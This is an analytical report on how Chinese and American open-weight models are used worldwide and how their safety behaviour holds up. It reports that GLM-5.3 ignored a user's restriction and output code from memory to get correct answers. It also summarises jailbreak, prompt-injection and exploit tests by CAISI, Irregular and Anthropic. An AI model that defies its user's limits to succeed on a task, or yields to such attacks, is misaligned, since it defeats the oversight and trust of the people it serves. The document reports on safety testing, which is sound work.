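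The rows are not quite comparable. The November figure leaves out every Chinese model below ninth place, so the full Chinese share was probably above 53%, though some of those models may be closed. The same method understates American use. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion tokens, or 9% of the total, but models further down the list handled another 80 trillion, and some of those models were surely American. Chinese volume fell by 6.7% that week while American volume rose by almost 30%, but *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, presented the week as a widening of China's lead.

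Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, handled about 80 of the 111 trillion tokens processed by Chinese models, so the Chinese lead on OpenRouter comes largely from that one model.

Token counts also measure how much work a model does, which is a poor guide to how many people use it. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a long task, sent 79% of the tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times, so one programmer's agent can use as many tokens as many people chatting. Counting requests instead of tokens reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. DeepSeek took first place by requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

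American models do better when measured by spending. Writing software to a specification is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and in November Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of it, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 10.1%. Customers seem to give cheap open models the bulk of the work and pay more for closed ones when a task is difficult. The bulk of the work probably matters more in determining which models become defaults.

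### OpenRouter against all AI use

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a news summary from February, put its share at 1 to 2% of all tokens and noted that it attracts people who favour open models. This is a loose estimate from a minor source, but company statements from the previous autumn support it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through the company's API, or about 60 trillion a week. Google said the same month that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 300 trillion a week. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion in the first week of December, about 1.5% of the three companies' combined volume. That total excludes the ChatGPT app, which would make OpenRouter's share smaller.

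OpenRouter has grown very fast since then, to 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026. Its share of the total may well be larger now, though the companies with closed models have grown too.

The gap is wider among consumers. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites an estimate that people downloaded Moonshot's Kimi app about 930,000 times in the week after K3 launched, including about 86,000 times in the United States. The worldwide total was three times the previous week's, but about a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly audience nine months earlier.

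Some published estimates of open models' share are much higher. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use, while Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which discusses Mozilla's report, gives 20%. Both put open models' share of revenue at 4%. Aubakirova and colleagues also measured a share of about a third on OpenRouter in late 2025, so Mozilla's figure may reflect use on that marketplace better than use worldwide.

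All these comparisons undercount the use of open models because they leave out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, which only open weights allow.

### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

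Any request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads K3 once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Download counts therefore favour small models, which are easier to download and test. About three quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and K3 is at least 280 times as large as any of these. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything published by OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and the French company Mistral combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

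Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size. They divide its downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. After 180 days, this ratio was about 20 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also did far better than its class. Developers clearly still use American models of this size when good ones are available.

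Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone has to choose a base model and put work into it. Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and Luong counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives in total. Llama's share fell to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Europe's share, which came almost entirely from Mistral's early models, fell from 58% to 4%.

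The count of derivatives relies on uploaders to name the parent model in a label. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted the June 2024 figures, and many of the remaining derivatives are presumably experiments that few people use. The count also omits private derivatives and does not show whether a derivative refuses the same requests as its parent.

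### Surveys and the "80%" claim

Surveys can capture some of this private use. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among developers using open models, 51% ran them in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models, so about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in a finished product and 45% had a closed one. Adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and East Asia, at 89%, and was 70% in Western Europe, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. These percentages combine open models from every country, so a developer using Llama counts the same as one using Qwen.

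A more famous figure is that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who in August 2025 gave his impression of the entrepreneurs who pitch to his firm: "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model."

Others repeated the figure with fewer qualifications. In March 2026 Luong still called it a partner's rough estimate, but applied it to American start-ups in general, saying they used Chinese base models to develop derivatives. China Economic Review's *Taking the lead* attributed to Reuters an estimate that around 80% of US technology start-ups use Chinese open-source models.

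Other versions apply the 80% only to companies that already use open models. If a quarter of start-ups use open models, for example, 80% of that quarter is a fifth of all start-ups. The narrower version is much easier to believe, because its figure is close to the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, which Lambert and Brand put at 73% in January 2026. The broader version requires at least 80% of all start-ups to use open models. In SlashData's survey, 79% of developers did, and at that rate practically all of the start-ups using open models would have to use a Chinese one.

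### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The best evidence of how companies use Chinese models comes from an inquiry by two US House committees. The chairmen wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, in April 2026, and to DoorDash in July. They published their findings on 20 November.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He also called the model "fast and cheap". Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese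 AI* (2026). The guests and hosts did not choose Qwen, and few probably know they are using it.

DoorDash engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It also uses American models. Andy Fang, one of DoorDash's founders, posted about giving lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6 (Quartz, 2026). The company's AI lab had found that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the Anthropic models it used before, at a lower cost.

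Anysphere went further and built its own product on a Chinese model. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model that it said could match the best from OpenAI and Anthropic for much less money. It disclosed only later that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Until then, programmers could use a derivative of a Chinese model without knowing it.

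The committees wanted to show a danger and picked companies whose use of Chinese models was already public, so the cases cannot show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The practice is also hard to measure. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one, so their use would not appear in any lab's revenue. Airbnb's fine-tuned models would not appear among the derivatives on Hugging Face unless the company published them. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise concluded that Chinese open-weight models are widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track.

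### National models

Governments also build on foreign open models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released a version adapted from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. Earlier versions were based on American models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and AI Singapore continued to offer one based on Gemma after the Qwen release.

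Malaysia is a weaker case. The government dropped its DeepSeek announcement so quickly that the episode is better evidence of American pressure than of Malaysians using DeepSeek.

A country can also train its own model instead of building on a foreign one. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. Few countries have the computers and researchers to do this, so adapting somebody else's model remains attractive.

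### What ties users to a model

A company that has fine-tuned a model cannot switch as easily as one that only sends requests to a host. It can reuse its training examples on another base model, but it must repeat the training and testing and then adjust the surrounding software. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system would take six months. That was the hardest case, and the company expected it could switch away from most of the others.

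Users of hosted open models have switched between them quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, Llama had 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August it had dropped out of the ten most used open models, the only ones their data covered each month. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. A model that Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released in December reached 27.2% within weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues saw the same pattern and attributed it to "low switching friction". Tunguz describes the lead among open models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, then to several others.

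People who build derivatives switch models more slowly than people who use hosted models. Mistral supplied most new derivatives at the end of 2023, Llama was ahead in the second half of 2024, and Qwen has led since. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, although Meta had released few models for a year and hosted traffic had long since moved to other models. This suggests that people have a slight attachment to models they already know how to work with.

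Most firms also keep more than one supplier. Half of the developers in the SlashData survey used open and closed models together, and DoorDash had its 25 Chinese model families alongside American ones. Developers' difficulties with open models mostly concern running them. When asked about their main challenges, 27% named infrastructure costs, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Mozilla found that developers who had given up open models were especially likely to name such operational problems. A company can leave open models entirely if running them becomes too much trouble, which limits how far any free model can bind its users.

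Popularity alone does not show lock-in, because users may choose a model simply for being good and cheap. Clearer evidence would be users staying with a model after a better or cheaper one appears, or accepting a price rise they could easily avoid. DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, and three months later its models still held the top two places on OpenRouter. This test is inconclusive, because by then DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, which may have been the best value even at the new prices.

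Qwen would be a better test of whether habit and accumulated tools keep developers from switching, since it has the most derivatives. Alibaba has promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models. If those models fall behind rival open models and developers still start most new derivatives from Qwen a year later, habit and tools will be keeping them there. Llama's decline suggests that developers would leave.

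## How the leading free models behave when released

People who build on Qwen, Kimi or GLM start with the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but without the safeguards around the developer's own service. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added several layers of protection. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, these included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training came with the released weights.

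Training can make a model strict on one subject and lax on another. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as with weapons or cyberattacks, and for ordinary harmful content, such as scam messages. Some also train them to avoid politically sensitive topics. Broadly, the leading Chinese models give more help with cyberattacks and biology than American models, and less information about Chinese politics.

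### Cyberattacks and biology

CAISI made the first large official comparison in September 2025, when it tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results show what a downloader gets. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as evidence that "American AI dominates", so the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had an interest in the outcome. But anyone can download the same DeepSeek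 models and repeat the test.

The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without adding filters for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses Zhipu's international name. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single-message requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, such as sabotage or getting past common security software. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and chose the most effective, but even that one tended to reduce the useful detail in the answers.

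CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task supplies a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives the model up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose.

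It is hard for any open-weight developer to decide which requests for exploits a model should refuse, because people who defend software also write exploits to test it. Refusals trained into the weights can depend only on what a request contains, not on who is asking.

Kimi K3 was similarly willing to attack in the July 2026 tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which covered only cyberattacks, but its skill limited it. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but in none of the 41 tasks could it run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models managed this in 20 tasks on average. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the assessment does not compare refusals.

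Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But when the security company Irregular ran the officially released weights through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, GLM-5.3 refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

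Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Using simple techniques, they got past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Irregular's result is consistent with this finding.

Zhipu does not seem to regard wide access to these skills as a mistake. It argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, instead of being controlled by a few closed-model companies. Zhipu and Anthropic therefore disagree about what responsible release means, and their safeguards also differ in strength.

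In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but far more than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much a would-be attacker could learn.

CAISI ran the Claude and GPT models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, including classifiers (separate programs that detect particular subjects), and ran the Chinese models without any filters. This is the right comparison for somebody choosing between an API and a download, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's training alone produces more refusals than Zhipu's.

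An American open-weight model would be a fairer comparison for GLM-5.2. CAISI's American group in 2025 included gpt-oss, and TechRepublic reports that American models complied with only 5 to 12% of harmful requests after a jailbreak. That suggests open-weight models need not have weak refusals. The safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 did not include gpt-oss, Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron, so they don't show whether the difference in 2026 was between countries or between open and closed models. This matters for who sets the world's defaults, because a company that wants to run its own model cannot download Claude and will choose between models such as GLM and Nemotron.

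### Ordinary harm and following instructions

In CAISI's 2025 tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to Just Security. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests, which suggests that the better Chinese models have improved, although GLM comes from a different company and CAISI used different requests.

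Official testers have paid less attention to hate speech, sexual content and advice on self-harm, which ordinary users are more likely to encounter than exploits. The public depends largely on developers' own reports for information about these harms. Google's model card for Gemma 3 (2025) describes tests for child safety and other harmful content, and lists their English-only prompts as a limitation. A company that deploys Gemma in Swahili or Bengali therefore knows little about how the model behaves by default in those languages.

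Models also differ in how they treat instructions from outsiders. An attacker can hide a command in an email to make an AI agent reading the inbox carry it out. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, placing them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

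GLM-5.3 was less reliable at following its own user's restrictions. Irregular asked it to find flaws in open-source code and told it not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output code from memory anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. The advice applies to closed models too, but a company that hosts the model itself has to do this testing on its own.

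### What Chinese law requires

Political refusals in Chinese models have a legal basis. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 generative AI services and 306 apps that had completed registration by November 2025.

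The administration also checks compliance. A campaign between April and July 2025 led the developer Baichuan to stop using data from questionable sources and led other developers to improve their blocking of politically sensitive content.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so a lab that only published weights for foreigners would probably fall outside them. But labs such as Moonshot and Zhipu serve Chinese customers with the same models they publish, and they have little commercial reason to train a second version without the political limits.

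Companies can restrict political content in training or in the service around the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) places chatbot services' filters in a line of Chinese internet censorship that runs from the Great Firewall to WeChat. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, some questions bring up a message suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation disappears. Someone who downloads a model avoids these filters but still gets any restrictions the developer added in training. Research by Naseh and colleagues, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that DeepSeek's R1 avoids politically charged questions in several languages, apparently because of its training and not just a filter on DeepSeek's API.

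### Tests of political content

The most systematic published study, from two American universities, is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They counted refusals and answers that contained none of the essential facts. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

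| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models (2023 to 2025) | 0 to 3% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

Inaccurate answers may mislead people more than refusals do, because a reader who doesn't know the facts cannot tell that anything is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. Political limits can also affect nonpolitical questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

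Pan and Xu considered whether something other than censorship could explain the gap. If Chinese models were weaker, or reflected different users' tastes, they should do just as badly on harmless questions. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the Measures took effect, which also fits a legal explanation. However, Pan and Xu point out that their study cannot prove causation, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how Qwen or Kimi behave now.

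DeepSeek's models seem to leave out information that they have. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, compared the model's visible reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive prompts. The reasoning often included sensitive material that the answer omitted or reworded.

How much of this reaches foreign users depends on the language they use. All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered much less than where the model came from. CAISI found a much larger effect of language when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, as often as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% of the time in English and rarely in Spanish and Arabic.

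The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and measured different things. The Kimi result weakens the concern that Chinese political limits will spread with the weights, at least for this model. A Brazilian company that builds a Portuguese customer-service assistant on Kimi is unlikely to pass on much Party doctrine. A Chinese-language newspaper using Kimi in Malaysia or Canada has more reason to worry, as does anyone who builds on R1, which avoids political questions across languages.

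### Political slant in American models

American models also have political leanings, although no law comparable to the Chinese Measures produces them. When the researcher David Rozado gave 24 chat models political orientation tests in 2024, most scored left of centre. Such tests make a model choose among fixed answers, so they are a rough guide to how it talks in ordinary conversation. Anthropic gave Claude 94% on its own published measure of political "even-handedness" (Fortune, 2026).

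Some American models also seem reluctant to criticise authoritarian rulers. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) summarises research in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised the leaders of democracies. The AI incident database entry attributes this to training data and safety mechanisms, but an AI wrote the summary and there is little evidence for either cause.

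The role of training data is better documented. Fortune reports that a study in *Nature* found that CulturaX, an open dataset developers use to train models, contains more than three million Chinese-language documents matching state media. In tests of commercial models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and several GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on such text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable.

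A government can therefore influence foreign models without releasing any of its own, by filling the web with text that other developers train on. This may matter as much as releasing free weights, especially for questions in Chinese. It also makes models from different countries harder to compare, because Chinese state media already partly shapes an American model's default answers on Chinese topics.

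### Distillation and inherited refusals

Distillation can also carry one developer's refusals into another developer's model, because a model trained on answers that include refusals learns to refuse the same kinds of questions. Naseh and colleagues reported that models distilled from R1 also avoided politically charged questions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, some based on Meta's Llama, so a model with an American base can pick up Chinese political refusals.

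American officials and companies say that Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. The White House made its own accusation against Moonshot in July, and China's Commerce Ministry rejected it. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because Anthropic holds the account records and Moonshot does not publish its training data.

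A resemblance between Kimi and Claude would be weak evidence that Kimi was trained on answers collected through Claude accounts. Claude's answers appear all over the public web, so a lab that trains on web text will pick up some of Claude's phrasing anyway. Closely matching decisions on unusual borderline requests would be more convincing, because two companies would be unlikely to draw the same line by chance.

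If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 may well have brought some of Claude's habits, such as how it plans a coding task, to people who have never used Claude. It is much less likely to have brought Claude's refusals. Anthropic said Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic tasks. A model learns nothing about those skills from a refusal, so a lab collecting exchanges to train on has good reason to discard refusals. The official tests support this, since K3 attempted the kind of attacks that safeguards on the public American models are meant to block.

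Those safeguards may have affected K3 indirectly. The Decoder suggested in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that distillation might explain why K3 lagged so far behind on exploits. A plausible mechanism is that the public versions of Claude block much of this work, so anyone collecting their answers would find few good exploits to learn from. In that case, American safeguards would have held back a Chinese model's abilities without teaching it to refuse. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into training it on security.

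A lab can use another company's model to strengthen the political limits on its own. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If Anthropic is right, labs that distil American models choose which behaviours to copy, and American defaults spread only as far as those labs find them useful.

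### Use restrictions in licences

A developer can also use the licence to prohibit uses that the model itself would not refuse. Meta's Llama comes with an acceptable use policy that forbids military uses, weapons development and various crimes. Google's terms for Gemma 3 had a similar list and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions. They also gave Google the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", a right that is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the model. DeepSeek's original model licence also prohibited military use.

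More recent releases have tended to drop such limits. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on use. GLM-5.2 has the same licence, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache licence and asked users, in a short policy, to obey the law. Google moved to the Apache licence with Gemma 4 in 2026. Kimi K3 has a custom licence, as TechInformed notes, but the terms that have attracted attention concern payment by large hosts.

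Meta's use restrictions on Llama can do little against someone determined to ignore them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back. A few days later Meta made an exception to the policy for American defence agencies and their contractors.

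Licences are hard to enforce. The developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and sue, possibly in a country whose courts will not help. Copyright also may not protect weights, since an algorithm rather than a person sets their values. Without copyright, a licence would work only as a contract, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Licences have more effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A firm like Airbnb would probably avoid a model whose terms forbade what it wanted to do. But such firms are the least likely to ask for malware, so the restrictions mainly constrain the users who pose the least risk.

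Nvidia's 2025 open model licence ended the right to use a model if the user disabled its safety guardrails without a comparable replacement. Such a clause is meant to preserve the model's default behaviour among the many ordinary companies that fine-tune it and may weaken its refusals in the process. Nvidia would still be unlikely to learn of a breach unless the company published the altered model.

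## What happens to safety tuning after release

Most open-weight licences have no clause like Nvidia's, so the people who receive a model decide what happens to its refusals. A model may pass through a hosting company, a firm that fine-tunes it and an application before it reaches a user. At each step somebody can keep, weaken, strengthen or replace the developer's safety tuning.

### From the weights to the user

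A host usually leaves the weights unchanged and chooses whether to add filters and monitoring. Anzen Research, which publishes small safety audits, tested Kimi K3 on two services. Moonshot's own service had a filter in front of the model, while the American host Together served the official weights without one. A customer who picks the cheaper of two hosts may never notice such a difference.

A firm that fine-tunes the model changes its weights, so the changes reach everyone who later uses that version. The firm can make the model stricter by adding examples of refusals to the training data, or unintentionally make it less strict.

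The developer of an application writes the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and decides what the model can do besides generate text. An assistant that can only look up bookings can do little harm even if its refusals are weak, but one that can run code on a company's servers can do a great deal. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, makes this point in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, saying that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model".

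The end user can only reword a request or choose another product, but someone who runs a model on a home computer fills all four roles at once.

| Who | How they can weaken the defaults | How they can strengthen or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Serve the model without filters, or in a compressed form that behaves differently | Add filters, monitoring and bans |
| Firm that fine-tunes | Train on data that erodes refusals, often by accident | Train on additional refusals |
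| Application developer | Write instructions that permit more | Write stricter instructions, filter answers, limit the model's tools |
| End user | Reword requests to get past refusals | Choose a stricter product |

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Mixing examples of refusals into the data helped, but the models still ended up less safe than before.

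For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

How much further training weakened refusals depended mostly on the type of data. Training on general instructions, including coding instructions, weakened refusals in 81 of 90 versions. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions did so in only three of 48, all of them versions of the same model. Llama 3.1 originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After a short round of general training it complied with 34 to 59%, but after the maths or medical training it still refused nearly all of them. A firm therefore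 seems much less likely to weaken a model's refusals by teaching it one narrow task than by training it to be a better all-round assistant.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or could still do so but refused less often. For each original model, they built a simple detector that separates the two kinds of request using the model's internal activity as it processes them, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked almost perfectly on all 138, including a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. A moment later, just before the fine-tuned models began to answer, their internal activity for harmful requests had drifted towards the pattern for harmless ones. The more it had drifted, the more often the model complied.

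This suggests that safety tuning teaches a model both to recognise harmful requests and to act on that recognition, and that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damages the second ability. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a derivative, because they do not have to teach the model again what counts as harmful. The firm's customers still get the harmful answer, even if the model recognises that the request is harmful.

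The size of the damage is hard to predict. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random starting conditions, and harmful compliance differed between runs by up to 26 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and also found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random starting conditions and the test settings. This may explain why studies disagree. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 on the same school maths problems caused a substantial loss of safety, which Cao and colleagues did not find. A firm therefore has to test its own derivative rather than rely on somebody else's test of a similar one.

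A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has to test its safety in every language the firm serves, because the damage may not show up in English. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The classifier flagged 5.2% of answers to harmful Korean requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, with no detectable change in English. The Korean increase was about as large when the training data contained no Korean.

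However, the classifier exaggerated the damage. In one training run it measured a rise of 14 points, while three native Korean speakers who did not know which model wrote each answer found rises of 6 to 10 points. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting partly to a change of style. Most studies of refusals use automatic judges, and some of their figures may be too high for the same reason. Cao and colleagues used two judges from different companies, which agreed on 98.7% of the answers from most of their models, but two automatic judges can share a bias.

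Published derivatives show the same mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. This suggests that a firm can add medical skill without losing refusals if it sets out to do so. Firms that reuse another developer's derivative face a harder problem, because they often do not know how it was trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes these firms' options as deploying the model, blocking it or patching it.

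Repairing damaged safety tuning usually has a drawback. Nikkumbh and colleagues added a few dozen of the original model's own refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. This reduced the Korean rise more than a more complicated technique did, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. A support assistant that turns away ordinary customers costs its owner money immediately, while failing to refuse a harmful request may never cost it anything. Firms therefore have a reason to leave the damage unrepaired even when they know about it.

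### Political limits in derivatives

The political limits in Chinese models might wear away in the same way, at least those in the weights rather than in the developer's own filters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about an activity in China than the same one about a foreign or fictional country. Requests to mobilise people met more refusals even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that some of the limits are in the weights.

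*R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherit its political refusals only imperfectly. People could also get past most of R1's own refusals with little effort.

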